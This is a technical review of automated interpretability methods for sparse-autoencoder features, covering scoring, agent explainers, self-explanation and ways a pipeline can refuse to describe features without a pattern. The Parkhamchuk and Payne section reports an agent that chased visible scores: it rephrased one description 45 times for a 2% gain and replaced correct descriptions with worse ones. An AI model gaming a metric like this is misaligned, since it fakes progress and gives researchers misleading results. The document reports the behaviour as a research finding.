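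S = average of [ log p(z | i) − log p(z | g) ]

In this formula, z is the description, i is the altered text, written with the feature strengthened, and g is the normal text. The scorer, a base model, receives one of the texts followed by a statement that it contains an amplified amount of something, with that something left blank, and calculates the probability that the description fills the blank. If "reputation" is 4% likely after the altered text and 1% likely after the normal one, the difference in log probability is log 4, or about 1.4.

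A strong enough intervention would make almost any feature easy to describe, because the model would write the same few words every time. Paulo and colleagues therefore adjust the strength for each feature until the model's predictions change by a fixed amount.

In layer 32, features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so some features that look unclear from the text that activates them have a describable effect. The relationship was weak, and there was little sign of it in early layers or in layer 41. The researchers also excluded about 30% of the dictionary because those features were active on fewer than 200 of the ten million tokens.

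Unlike a list of promoted tokens, the intervention score can indicate that a feature has nothing to describe. Features from an SAE with random weights scored clearly lower than those from a trained SAE, even in late layers, and so did descriptions that the researchers had assigned to the wrong features. A feature that scores no better than these controls has no effect that the explainer could describe.

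Output features may be fairly common. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne examined delphi's descriptions of 50 features in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and found 19 of them inadequate. Seven of the 19 described the activating text when the feature was better described by its effect. Such features don't necessarily look unclear. One of them predicts words related to applications. Delphi's description of its activating text had a detection score of 0.855, while a human description of its effect scored 0.55. A pipeline that checked only low-scoring features for output features would have missed it.

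### Experiments on new texts

An explainer can also test its ideas instead of only reading examples. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, built an agent for this, a system in which a language model (here GPT-5) works in several steps and chooses what to do next:

1. It reads the feature's ten top activating examples and writes four hypotheses.
2. For each hypothesis, it writes a text that should activate the feature, and the system measures the activation.
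3. It accepts, rejects or revises the hypothesis, or keeps it and tries a different text.
4. When every hypothesis has a verdict or the turns run out, it combines the accepted ones into a description.

One feature in Qwen3-4B had the description "English negative contractions using 'n't'". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature at all, and narrowed the description to "can't".

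Han and colleagues compared the agent with Neuronpedia's method, using GPT-5 for both, on ten features in each of four layers of three models. Averaged over the 12 layers, the share of sentences written from the description that strongly activated the feature was 0.59 for the agent and 0.30 for Neuronpedia's method. The correlation between predicted and real activations on existing text improved less, from 0.64 with Neuronpedia's method to 0.71 with the agent. The sentence-writing test favours the agent, which has practised writing texts that activate the feature. The correlation is more informative about the description itself, because it uses examples that the agent had not seen.

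*Multi-shot AutoInterp* (2026) focuses on features that are hard to interpret. Its agents also form hypotheses, run experiments on new texts and revise their descriptions, and achieved 7.7% higher prediction accuracy than existing methods. One feature that at first seemed opaque to the researchers turned out to activate on tokens that represent conceptual parallelism. The researchers conclude that features may seem uninterpretable only because people and models usually get just one attempt to describe them. But an average gain of 7.7% could come from a few features becoming clear or from slightly better wording for many.

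Parkhamchuk and Payne found no gain from an agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, that could draw examples from the whole activation range, write texts to refute its own hypothesis, and strengthen the feature to see what the model wrote. They compared the agent with delphi and with human experts on 27 features. The average in the table also includes an embedding score.

| Explainer | Detection | Fuzzing | Average | Features on which it scored best |
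|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The agent could see the scores while it worked, and it focused on raising them at the expense of investigating the features. For one feature, it tested four theories in five rounds and then rephrased its description 45 times, which raised the score by 2%. It rarely used the tool for strengthening features, because what it learned that way didn't raise the score. In several runs, it found a correct description and then replaced it with a worse one.

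The human result suggests that the problem was partly in the scoring. The experts tried to cover weak activations and exceptions, which made their descriptions harder for the scorer to apply. They described one feature as responding to "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and to "to" in "to date". That description had a detection score of 59%, while delphi's description, "The phrase 'so far'", had 97.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the experts' descriptions better, but they designed the criteria for quality themselves.

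They also offer weak evidence that some features have no good description. They grouped the 27 features by how much of the total activation falls on the single most common token. The best score by any method averaged 91.6% for features where that share was at least half, and 76.7% for features where it was below a tenth. The evidence is weak because each of these groups had only five features, and because a scorer that can't apply complicated descriptions would produce the same difference.

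The disagreement with SAGE is smaller than it looks. Experiments helped SAGE most in predicting which new texts would activate a feature, which Parkhamchuk and Payne did not measure. On existing text, the gain from experiments was small in one study and absent in the other. The studies also used different models, and a stronger model may design better experiments.

Cost limits how widely these agents can be used. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agents cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, or between $102,000 and $446,000 for a dictionary of 262,144 features. Unscored delphi descriptions for the same number of features would cost about $52 at the price that Paulo and colleagues give.

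### Several descriptions for one feature

SAGE keeps every hypothesis that passes its tests, so one feature can receive several descriptions. A feature in layer 3 of Qwen3-4B received two: the word "amnesty", and a group of words that included "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong" but not "Amsterdam", "hamster" or "Ingolstadt". Anyone who saw only the activating examples might well have called this feature unclear. The new description identifies the words that activate it, but it is closer to a list of test results than to a concept.

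PRISM, a framework from 2025, also gives a feature several descriptions and treats polysemanticity as something to report. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents an agent, InterpAgent, that also labels polysemantic features. It tests each hypothesis about a feature on 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 that should not, and ranks the hypotheses on seven measures. If two hypotheses with different meanings both do well and neither is better on every measure, the agent marks the feature as polysemantic and reports both.

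For one feature in Gemma 2, the initial description was about knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. After revision, all the leading hypotheses mentioned informal French. For another feature, the hypotheses never converged. They included "coding snippets and equations" and terms from medical research, and the agent marked the feature as polysemantic.

The agent may also give that label to features that are only noise. The ranking only compares hypotheses with one another, so several poor ones can tie as easily as several good ones. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that all hypotheses perform about equally when a feature is poorly defined or polysemantic. The agent also requires a minimum coherence score, which a language model assigns after reading the hypothesis and some of the activating examples, so whether a noise feature gets the label depends on how strictly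 that model scores.

Testing the descriptions together on new texts would distinguish the two cases better. Suppose all text falls into 50 equally common topics and a feature has descriptions for five of them. If the feature responds to those five topics, the descriptions fit all its new activating texts and only 10% of random text, which gives a balanced accuracy of ½ (1 + 0.9), or 0.95. If the feature is noise and the explainer picked five topics that appeared in the snippets by chance, the descriptions fit only 10% of the new activating texts too, and the balanced accuracy is ½ (0.1 + 0.9), or 0.5. The noise feature would score higher on the original snippets, because the topics came from them.

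### Translating a direction into words

Researchers can also put a feature's direction into a language model and ask the model what it means, whereas all the methods so far collect evidence for an explainer to interpret. In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) asked the subject model for the meaning of the word "X". They replaced the model's internal list of numbers at the position of "X" with the feature's decoder direction, multiplied by a scale factor. The model then completed the sentence as if the direction were a word.

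The model gives contradictory answers if the scale is too low and generic ones, such as a word or phrase "used to refer to something specific", if it is too high. The researchers therefore generated explanations at 32 scales and chose among them using two measurements. The first, self-similarity, is the cosine similarity between the feature's direction and the model's activity in layer 16 at the end of the prompt. The second is the entropy of the model's prediction for the first word of its answer, which is high when the model is uncertain.

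They then examined 100 features where a language model had judged that the self-explanation and Neuronpedia's description disagreed. By their stricter standard, only the self-explanation was correct for 20 features, only Neuronpedia's description was correct for 21, and both were wrong for 15. The two methods evidently make different mistakes, so reading both can help describe some features that one method gets wrong. But GPT-3.5 wrote Neuronpedia's descriptions from only a few examples, so they were easier to match than current ones.

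Self-explanation works poorly for features that respond to spelling. For a feature active on words starting with "Char", the model gave meanings such as a gift (apparently from "charity") and something pleasant or charming. Asking the model to repeat "X" rather than define it helped with such features.

Two signs can roughly indicate when this method has failed. Low self-similarity at every scale usually means that the explanation is wrong, and a failed attempt to repeat "X" often produces a blank or the word "repeat". But one feature with low self-similarity had a partly correct explanation, and another with high self-similarity had a wrong one. The threshold for low self-similarity also differs between layers. Even when these signs correctly indicate a failure, they show only that the subject model couldn't put the direction into words. Another method might still find a pattern.

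More recent work trains models for this task. SAEVerbalizer, by Meng and colleagues, adds a feature's direction to the model's activity at the end of a fixed prompt, after scaling the direction to a fifth of that activity's average length. The later layers are trained to produce the description that Neuronpedia gives for the feature. After training, the model needs no activating examples and can describe features that were not in its training data.

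The best version, based on Gemma 3 27B and trained on 48,000 features, produced descriptions that matched Neuronpedia's for 52% of the test features. Without that training, the same model matched less than 2%. The standard was lenient, since a description counted as a match if it was broader or narrower than Neuronpedia's or directly associated with it. Where the descriptions didn't match, the new model's may sometimes be better. For example, it described a feature that is consistently active on "forever" as "forever", while Neuronpedia's description is "lasting, enduring, eternal states".

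The choice of training data is a serious problem for unclear features. Meng and colleagues kept only features with a coherent pattern and a description that fitted it, although most of the features they had inspected by hand lacked one or both. The model therefore never trained on an example where the right answer was "no pattern", and it will write up to 15 tokens about any direction. The scored test sets had no such examples either, so the model's agreement with Neuronpedia doesn't measure how often it invents descriptions for the excluded features.

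Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to describe its own SAE features, also with descriptions from Neuronpedia. They tested all methods on 1,550 new features:

| Source of the description | Similarity to Neuronpedia's description | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 76 | 45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained, best of five scales | 40 | 36 |
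| Description of the most similar training feature | 59 | 34 |
| Neuronpedia | 100 | 43 |

Both measures have a maximum of 100. The trained model's descriptions predicted activations slightly better than the Neuronpedia descriptions it was supposed to reproduce. Li and colleagues attribute this to noise in Neuronpedia's descriptions. A model can't learn errors that follow no rule, so it will tend to reproduce only what similar features have in common. It would still learn consistent errors, such as calling every mixture "formal language".

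Copying the description of the most similar training feature already gives a similarity of 59. When a trained model cannot interpret a direction, it may similarly describe a neighbouring feature instead. Li and colleagues warn that in high-stakes settings, people must always check such descriptions with more rigorous methods.

Related tools translate a model's internal activity as a whole, without first splitting it into features. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this was proving tractable, and that Anthropic was starting to rely on it to monitor its models in production. The team does not yet trust the tools enough to make them a primary line of defence.

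### More attempts and more false patterns

Some unclear features do have a pattern that the first explainer missed, but the studies don't establish how many. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' gain of 5 to 10 percentage points applies to random features, many of which were already clear. Even if the whole gain came from unclear features, output evidence would have made only a minority of them describable in any dictionary where more than 40% are unclear, as in DECODE's case. Agents might make more of them describable, though Parkhamchuk and Payne's results give little reason to expect a large effect from today's scores. So the claim that few features are beyond description remains mostly a hope for SAE features, even if Cammarata is right about neurons.

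The danger of trying harder is easy to calculate. If a false description has probability q of passing a test, the probability that at least one of n independent false descriptions passes is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A quarter of Paulo and colleagues' random descriptions scored above 0.57 on fuzzing, so with that cut-off, a false description passes 25% of the time. Among five independent false descriptions, at least one passes 76% of the time, and among 25, at least one almost always does. An agent's attempts aren't independent, because each one builds on the last, but the agent also learns from the scores which wording is likely to pass.

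The same effect can make revision look better than it is. In Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's study, each feature had four revised descriptions and one original, so a revised one would rank first 80% of the time by chance. They report that a revised description ranked first for 79% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet and only 64% with GPT-4o mini, so with GPT-4o mini the original ranked first more often than chance. One of the seven measures also gives higher scores to descriptions that fit tokens the researchers marked at random.

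Parkhamchuk and Payne saw a similar effect when a simple script that tried several ways of writing a description and kept the highest-scoring one beat both delphi and the full agent. An agent therefore has to beat a one-shot explainer that gets the same number of attempts to show that its experiments reveal something.

Whatever the method, the final description needs to be tested on texts that weren't used to write or choose it. A description of a real pattern should still score well on these texts, while one that passed earlier by luck should fall to about 0.5 on detection or fuzzing.

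## How a pipeline can refuse to describe a feature

A pipeline that keeps generating descriptions will eventually find one that passes by luck, so it needs a rule for when to stop. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on abstention, which it defines as a language model's refusal to answer a query. It distinguishes queries that have no answer from cases where the model isn't confident enough in its answer. Examples that share nothing are like a query with no answer, and a pipeline can check for them before it asks for a description. The explainer can also decline while reading the examples. If it instead writes a description that fits the feature badly, the pipeline can detect this only when it scores the description.

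### An "Uninterpretable" option in the prompt

The simplest method is to give the explainer a word to use when it refuses to describe a feature. *SAE Interprets MoE* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and sends every token to a few of them. The researchers trained SAEs with about a million features on three of the layers. To find out what the experts in one layer do, they had GPT-5.5 describe up to 2,000 features for each of that layer's 128 experts.

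For each feature, GPT-5.5 sees:

- the five top activating examples and five random ones from the rest, with activations
- the ten tokens that the feature most promotes and the ten that it most suppresses
- the feature's layer, with a note on what features at that depth usually look like

The language model answers with a short phrase, preferably two to six words, and a confidence rating of High, Medium or Low. If the examples and the tokens are both incoherent, it should write "Uninterpretable" and rate its confidence as Low. The prompt includes the line "Forced labels are worse than honest abstention" under the heading "Honesty Rule".

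Other rules in the prompt make it harder for the explainer to give a vague description instead of refusing. It may not use phrases of the form "xxx-related" or "xxx words", and it must reject any hypothesis that even one example contradicts. The random examples also help, because they can reveal a mixture that the top examples hide. Zhuo and colleagues found that top examples are often so alike that the explainer fixates on their wording.

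But the rule about contradictions is too strict if taken literally. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is weakly active on other monuments, so one weakly activating example could rule out a good description. A polysemantic feature would get the same "Uninterpretable" label as a noise feature, even if it has two clear patterns, because no single pattern covers every example.

Zhuo and colleagues don't report how many features GPT-5.5 refused to describe, but another of their results gives a rough limit. GPT-5.5 judged that 86.7% of the descriptions for one expert were about Java development, so refused features made up at most 13.3% of the sample if they were kept in it. The same reasoning gives limits of 21%, 22% and 41% for three other experts. These four experts have unusually clear themes, so the limits may not apply to the rest. Without a count of refusals, or a test on features with known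 patterns, it's unclear whether GPT-5.5 refuses too rarely or too often.

Most prompts don't explicitly let the model decline to describe a feature. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), for example, gives GPT-4o eight top activating examples and asks it to "infer the common characteristic" of the tokens in a single sentence. A model can still decline, as the "unclear" entries on Neuronpedia show, but its refusals are harder to count and filter when the prompt doesn't specify a fixed word for them.

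### A minimum number of matching examples

"Uninterpretable" leaves the explainer to decide how many exceptions are too many, and the human experts in the DECODE study disagreed on exactly that. The prompt in *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) sets a number instead. A language model reads ten typical strong activations of a feature and assigns one of three levels:

| Level | Condition |
|---|---|
| 0 | no reusable rule covers at least six examples |
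| 1 | one rule about the surface of the text, such as an exact word or a piece of markup, explains at least eight |
| 2 | one coherent concept is the best explanation for at least six |

The model must also list the examples that match, so a person can check its answer. The paper uses this prompt to classify 1,000 sampled features rather than to catalogue features, but a pipeline could treat level 0 as a refusal. No level covers a surface rule that matches six or seven examples.

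Requiring at least six matches out of ten prevents the explainer from describing a topic that happens to appear in three snippets out of 40. If a property applies to 10% of all text, the probability that at least six of ten random snippets have it is about 1 in 6,800. But a model can consider many properties, and with 1,000 independent ones this common, at least one would reach six matches about 14% of the time. A property that applies to half of all text reaches six matches 38% of the time, so the prompt also has to rule out generic answers, which it does by excluding "generic topical consistency".

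Meng and colleagues used a filter of this type to choose training data for SAEVerbalizer. A language model reads a feature's existing description and its examples, then rates from 1 to 5 how consistent the marked tokens are in meaning or function. A rating of 1 means they are mostly unrelated. The prompt instructs the model to give a low rating when the description simply lists several things, "even when each individual example matches one listed word". This filter also rejects polysemantic features, which suited Meng and colleagues because they wanted features with one meaning. Its weakness is that the model sees the description along with the examples, and may look for a match, as the anchored expert did with "missing".

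### Measuring similarity before the explainer runs

A pipeline can also measure how coherent the examples are without using a language model to judge them. The Auto-Interpretability Router (AIR) does this with a small embedding model, like the one in embedding scoring. It makes eight comparisons for each feature. Six use different parts of the feature's top ten examples, excluding duplicates: the most active tokens, the tokens just before them, the tokens just after them, and windows of three different lengths. Another uses the tokens that the feature promotes, and the last uses those that it suppresses.

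For each comparison, AIR calculates two weighted averages:

intra = average cosine similarity between pairs of the feature's examples

inter = average cosine similarity between the feature's examples and the centre of the pool

The pool contains the examples of all the features in the study. AIR then draws many random sets of examples from the pool, calculates the same averages for them, and standardises the feature's values:

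z = (feature's value − mean of the random sets) / standard deviation of the random sets

The final score is high when the examples are more alike than random ones and differ from the pool as a whole. The second condition penalises examples that are alike only because they are generic. AIR sends the explainer the type of text with the highest score. If no score reaches a threshold, AIR labels the feature obscure, and the pipeline can skip it.

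Feature 215906 in layer 16 of a set of transcoders for Gemma 3 27B has activating examples with no clear pattern, including African history, technical documentation on databases, Python code and tourist guides to Venice. Neuronpedia's 2025 prompt produced the description "hashtags", and the older token-activation prompt produced "concepts related to specific, focused subjects". Both descriptions had fuzzing scores close to chance. AIR found no meaningful similarity in any of the eight comparisons, so a pipeline that used AIR would have produced neither description.

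AIR's developer tested it on 500 random features from these transcoders, with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as both explainer and scorer. When AIR described every feature, it had a slightly higher average fuzzing score than Neuronpedia's 2025 prompt, and the explainer used about a ninth as many tokens. The average was much higher in a version that left out the obscure features and those AIR had matched to promoted or suppressed tokens.

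Most or all of that further rise could come from leaving out hard features. Suppose 60 features have descriptions that score 0.8 and 40 have descriptions that score 0.5. The average is 0.68, and dropping the 40 raises it to 0.8 without improving any descriptions. The developer acknowledges that the excluded features would have scored badly, but considers the exclusion fair because AIR can identify them with almost no effort. That is a good argument for the filter, but a fair comparison would score the other prompts on the same remaining features.

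AIR can also be wrong in both directions. Feature 151584 in layer 23 is active on big O notation, which computer scientists use to describe how long a program takes. AIR found the examples most similar when it compared only the active tokens, all of which were "O", so it sent the explainer only those tokens. The explainer described the feature as "exclamations of surprise or uncertainty", which scored close to chance. The feature had passed the filter and would have been easy to describe with the right evidence.

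AIR is likely to make the opposite error with features that respond to spelling, because embedding models mainly compare meanings. "Coffee" and "coffin" share their first four letters but have unrelated meanings, so AIR might classify the "coff" feature as obscure. It might also misclassify polysemantic features. If five of the ten examples are about one topic and five about another, only 20 of the 45 pairs share a topic, which lowers the average.

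Taking the highest of eight scores makes it easier for noise to pass. If a random set of examples had a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold in each comparison, and the comparisons were independent, it would exceed the threshold at least once 34% of the time. The real figure should be lower because the comparisons overlap, but the threshold should still be set for the highest score rather than for a single score. AIR's developer suggests passing obscure features to people or stronger models, so a refusal need not be final.

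### Finding the example that doesn't belong

Paulo and Belrose also test features without a description, but they use a reader instead of an embedding model. The reader sees five snippets of 32 tokens. Four of them activate the feature, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. Angle brackets mark the active tokens in the four activating snippets and a similar number of random tokens in the intruder. The reader has to pick the intruder, and a random guess is right 20% of the time. In each test, the four activating snippets come from the same decile of the activation range, and the feature's score is the reader's accuracy averaged over the deciles.

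The two researchers did the test themselves for 105 features of SAEs on SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. They found the intruder 64% of the time on average, and 78% with the most strongly activating examples. Their accuracy was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for only one in seven. They conclude that few features are uninterpretable.

One in seven is far below the 43% to 46% that the DECODE classifiers labelled as noise, or the 77.5% that had no coherent pattern in the sample Meng and colleagues inspected. The subject models, SAEs and tasks all differ. Someone can often pick the odd one out after noticing that just two or three snippets are alike, which is easier than finding a pattern that covers 20.

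To see how this affects polysemantic features, suppose a feature responds to several equally common topics, the intruder is about something else, and the reader can tell which snippets share a topic. If more than one snippet shares a topic with no other, the reader guesses among them. The table compares the reader's expected accuracy with the detection score of a description that covers only one of the topics.

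| Number of topics | Intruder accuracy | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.75 |
| 5 | 40% | 0.60 |
| 10 | 29% | 0.55 |
| Guessing | 20% | 0.50 |

A feature with two topics looks fairly clear in the intruder test, even though there may be no single phrase that describes it. A feature with ten topics scores below 30% and looks like noise. So the test measures how alike a few examples are, and a pipeline that refuses features scoring below 30% would also refuse some that have many real patterns.

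A cut-off also needs enough trials. With 15 sets of snippets, a reader who is guessing on a feature with no pattern will score at least 30% about 16% of the time, and a reader whose true accuracy on a feature is 40% will score below 30% about 22% of the time. With 50 sets, these error rates drop to about 6% and 5%.

Only language models could do that many trials for a whole dictionary. With 50 sets per feature, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human results. In a related comparison, Llama 3.1 70B agreed fairly well with the human results (0.76), but the 8-billion-parameter Llama agreed much less (0.52) and found the intruder only 27% of the time. The human readers mostly did better than Claude, so a pipeline that relied on Claude's answers would tend to refuse too many features.

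For this reason, Paulo and Belrose also tried a cheaper test with embeddings. They take one activating text as a query and calculate

Δ = average similarity to other activating texts − average similarity to non-activating texts

They repeat this with a non-activating query, swapping the two groups, and compute an AUROC from the results. With an ordinary embedding model, the scores correlated only weakly with human accuracy on the intruder test (0.42), perhaps because the model could not interpret the marks around the active tokens. Training the model further for the task raised the correlation to 0.78. The weak result with the ordinary model casts some doubt on AIR, which also uses ordinary embedding models, although AIR selects the relevant tokens instead of marking them. The training data came from about 300 features that had already scored above 0.7 on fuzzing and detection, so the trained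 model may be best at recognising patterns that explainers can already describe.

A feature can pass the intruder test without having a good description. Paulo and Belrose call a feature interpretable if a person can distinguish its activating examples from others, even if its meaning doesn't fit into a short phrase. This definition is reasonable for comparing SAEs, but a pipeline has to write the phrase, so some features that pass will still get bad descriptions. Conversely, output features can fail the test even though their effect is easy to describe.

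### Refusing after scoring

Delphi handles refusal after scoring. Paulo and colleagues expect the description to score poorly if the feature has no simple interpretation, so a user can filter it out. This needs no extra computation because the pipeline already calculates the scores, but someone has to choose a cut-off.

The scores of descriptions assigned at random are a starting point. On fuzzing, their median was 0.51 and the middle half lay between 0.45 and 0.57. If they roughly follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation is

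(0.57 − 0.45) / 1.35 ≈ 0.09

About 5% of random descriptions would then score above 0.66, and about 1% above 0.72. Judging by the scores of delphi's real descriptions, a pipeline would refuse to describe a little under a quarter of all features with a cut-off of 0.66, and more than a third with a cut-off of 0.72.

Scoring on more texts would not help much. With 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts, random errors alone should produce a standard deviation of at most about 0.035, so most of the spread must have another cause. For example, a wrong description may happen to fit a feature's activating texts better or worse than the non-activating ones, and that difference would remain on new texts from the same feature.

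The choice of baseline matters too. With an untrained SAE as the baseline, the same calculation gives a cut-off of 0.67, close to the one from random descriptions. But Heap and colleagues found such similar scores for trained and randomised versions of a large model that no cut-off could separate them. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing any interpretability finding against a randomised version of the network, and point out that different random baselines test different things. To decide whether to keep a description, a pipeline needs to test whether it fits the feature better than a made-up one would. Random descriptions test this more directly than random networks do, although a description written for another feature may be more specific than one that an explainer invents for a mixture.

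Any cut-off will also reject some features that have a good description. The feature that promotes words about reputation had a detection score of 0.6, so a detection cut-off of 0.66 would remove it. A low score therefore justifies recording only that no description passed, not that the feature has no pattern. Noisy features can also pass. In the DECODE study, Kim and colleagues found that a lenient cut-off labelled 58% of the noisy features as well-explained.

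Using two filters lets through fewer noise features but refuses more clear ones. Suppose that a similarity filter and a score cut-off each let through 20% of noise features and refuse 10% of clear ones, and that their errors are independent. Together, they let through 4% of the noise features and refuse 19% of the clear ones. Their errors probably overlap, since both filters depend on the activating examples, so the real reduction in noise would be smaller.

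### Why scores discourage refusal

A refusal predicts nothing about where a feature is active. If a detection scorer receives "no pattern" as the description, it has no basis for telling the texts apart. Whether it accepts everything, rejects everything or guesses, its balanced accuracy should be about 0.5. A description such as "words in formal contexts" might fit 60% of the activating texts and 50% of the others, which gives

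½ (0.6 + 0.5) = 0.55

The vague description gets the higher score even if the difference between 60% and 50% is a coincidence and the feature is noise.

A specific guess also usually raises the expected score. Suppose a correct description scores 0.75, a wrong one scores 0.5, and the explainer is right with probability q. A guess then has an expected score of 0.5 + 0.25q, which is higher than 0.5 whenever q is above zero. Guessing is therefore better than declining to answer, as in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers.

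Pipelines that use scores to choose or improve descriptions create this incentive. When Choi and colleagues kept the best of 25 descriptions, a candidate that said "no pattern" would have scored lower than almost any other. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent, which rephrased one description 45 times to raise its score, had no incentive to give up. Paulo and colleagues suggest using scores as feedback to train explainers. If refusals are scored like ordinary descriptions, this training will tend to remove them.

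The usual remedy is to penalise wrong answers. If a correct description earns 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong description −c, guessing is worthwhile only if

q − c(1 − q) > 0, or q > c / (1 + c)

With c = 1, the explainer should guess if it is more than 50% sure, and with c = 3, more than 75% sure. Wen and colleagues describe earlier work that trained models with this type of reward, which ranks abstaining above answering incorrectly. It is harder to apply to features because the only easy way to decide which descriptions are wrong is to use a score with the faults already described.

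Average scores need care for the same reason. Suppose 40 of 100 features are noise, and descriptions of the other 60 average 0.8. If each refusal counts as 0.5, a pipeline that refuses the noise features and one that invents chance-level descriptions for them both average 0.68, so the first gets no credit for refusing. If refusals are excluded, the first averages 0.8, but a pipeline that refuses features because they are difficult could reach the same average. Reporting the share of features described alongside the average shows how many features a team left out, but not whether those features were noise.

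### Testing refusal with known answers

To find out whether a pipeline refuses the right features, researchers need cases where they know the answer. They could build a fake feature by taking one snippet each from 40 different real features, with the original marks and activations. Any pattern in the set would be a coincidence, so the explainer should refuse. They would mix these sets with features whose pattern they know, such as the first-letter features in the absorption study, and measure two rates:

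- the share of shuffled sets that the explainer describes anyway
- the share of clear features that it refuses

Testing the explainer on sets in which half the snippets come from one feature would show how much contamination it tolerates. At delphi's price of $200 per million descriptions, 10,000 shuffled sets would cost about $2.

Nobody seems to have published this test for an explainer with a refusal option, but several studies come close. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) sorts a feature's examples into clusters and describes each cluster. As a control, it replaced the examples with random sentences and shuffled them among the clusters. The explainer still wrote descriptions, which scored about as well as guessing. This shows that baseless descriptions score poorly, at least on average. It doesn't show whether the explainer would have declined to write them if it could. AIR's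 random sets are also a shuffled control, but only for the similarity score.

The human annotators in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* could say that a set of sentences had no clear pattern, an option that explainer models usually lack. They rarely reported a pattern in random sentences, but they saw only 29 random sets, so the true rate of such false reports could be anywhere from about 6% to 31%.

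The closest test of a language model comes from genomics. Biologists often have a set of genes that behave alike in an experiment and want to name their shared function. In *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*, Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues (2024) asked five language models to name such sets and rate their confidence from 0 to 1. They told the models to answer "System of unrelated proteins" instead of giving a name if their confidence was 0.

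One study tested GPT-4 on 100 gene sets from the Gene Ontology, a reference database of gene functions, and on two altered versions of each, one with half its genes replaced at random and one with all of them replaced. GPT-4 refused to name 87% of the fully random sets, and it gave high or medium confidence to 98% of the real ones. It was also less confident about the half-random sets. A standard statistical test that compares a gene set with the database found no significant match for 85% of the fully random sets, but it usually found one for the half-random sets.

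Gemini Pro and Mixtral Instruct named real sets about as well as GPT-4 but did worse on random sets, where they were falsely confident. An explainer's skill at describing clear features may therefore be a poor guide to whether it can recognise when there is nothing to describe. Refusing well doesn't guarantee good names either. In the larger benchmark of real sets, GPT-4 confidently recovered the database's name or a more general one in only 73% of cases.

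Hu and colleagues also gave GPT-4 300 gene sets from experiments, whose answers nobody knew. It named 44% of them and refused the rest. Their results are encouraging for feature description, because a current explainer with a clear option to refuse should be able to do at least as well as a 2024 version of GPT-4. But GPT-4 had probably read about many of the genes and their functions, whereas an explainer has to find the pattern in the snippets.

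Shuffled snippets may also be easier to refuse than the examples of a real noise feature. The human annotators usually found a pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a random direction, so an explainer that refuses every shuffled set might still describe most noise features. Random directions would be a harder test, but it is less clear whether the explainer should refuse them, since the examples may share a real pattern even if the model doesn't use the direction.

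Shuffled sets could also serve as training data for an explainer, giving a model like SAEVerbalizer the examples of "no pattern" that its training lacked. A survey by Wen and colleagues describes a similar 2023 study, in which Neeman and colleagues trained models to answer "unanswerable" when the accompanying document was empty or random. Other studies in the survey found that this type of training can make models refuse questions they could have answered, and researchers disagree about whether the skill carries over to new subjects. An explainer trained this way might learn to recognise shuffled sets without getting better at recognising noise, or might start refusing to describe features that are merely difficult.

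## What refusal changes in a feature catalogue

Every description in a catalogue is a claim about what a feature responds to. When a pipeline refuses to describe a feature, it removes a claim that may have been right or wrong. Whether refusal is worthwhile therefore depends on how many right and wrong claims it removes.

### Coverage and precision

The calculation needs four numbers:

- π, the share of features that have a pattern
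- s, the chance that the pipeline describes a feature that has one
- a, the chance that such a description is right
- r, the chance that the pipeline refuses a feature that has no pattern

The pipeline describes a share πs of the features because they have a pattern and it didn't refuse them. It also describes a share (1 − π)(1 − r) that it should have refused. Together these give

coverage = πs + (1 − π)(1 − r)

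Only the first group can have right descriptions, and a share a of them do, so

precision = πsa / coverage

Precision here is the share of a catalogue's descriptions that are right, whereas earlier it applied to a single description.

Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 features, half of them have a pattern (π = 0.5), and 80% of the descriptions written for those are correct (a = 0.8). If the pipeline never refuses (s = 1, r = 0), every feature gets a description and 40% of the descriptions are correct. If it instead describes 90% of the features with a pattern and refuses 70% of those without one, coverage falls to 60% and precision rises to 60%. The catalogue then has about 660 fewer correct descriptions and about 5,900 fewer wrong ones.

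The next table varies the assumptions, with a = 0.8 throughout.

| Pipeline | π | s | r | Coverage | Precision | Right ones lost | Wrong ones removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never refuses | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses fairly well | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 60% | 0.60 | 660 | 5,900 |
| Refuses at random | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.40 | 2,620 | 3,930 |
| Refuses mainly difficult features that have a pattern | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 70% | 0.34 | 2,620 | 2,290 |
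| Refuses fairly well, few unclear features | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 87% | 0.79 | 1,250 | 880 |

Comparing the formula with its value when nothing is refused, which is πa, shows that refusal raises precision exactly when

s > 1 − r

For refusal to raise precision, the pipeline must be more likely to describe a feature with a pattern than one without. This condition doesn't involve π or a, so it applies to any dictionary. Random refusal leaves precision unchanged and only makes the catalogue smaller. A pipeline that mostly refuses difficult features with a real pattern makes the catalogue smaller and less reliable.

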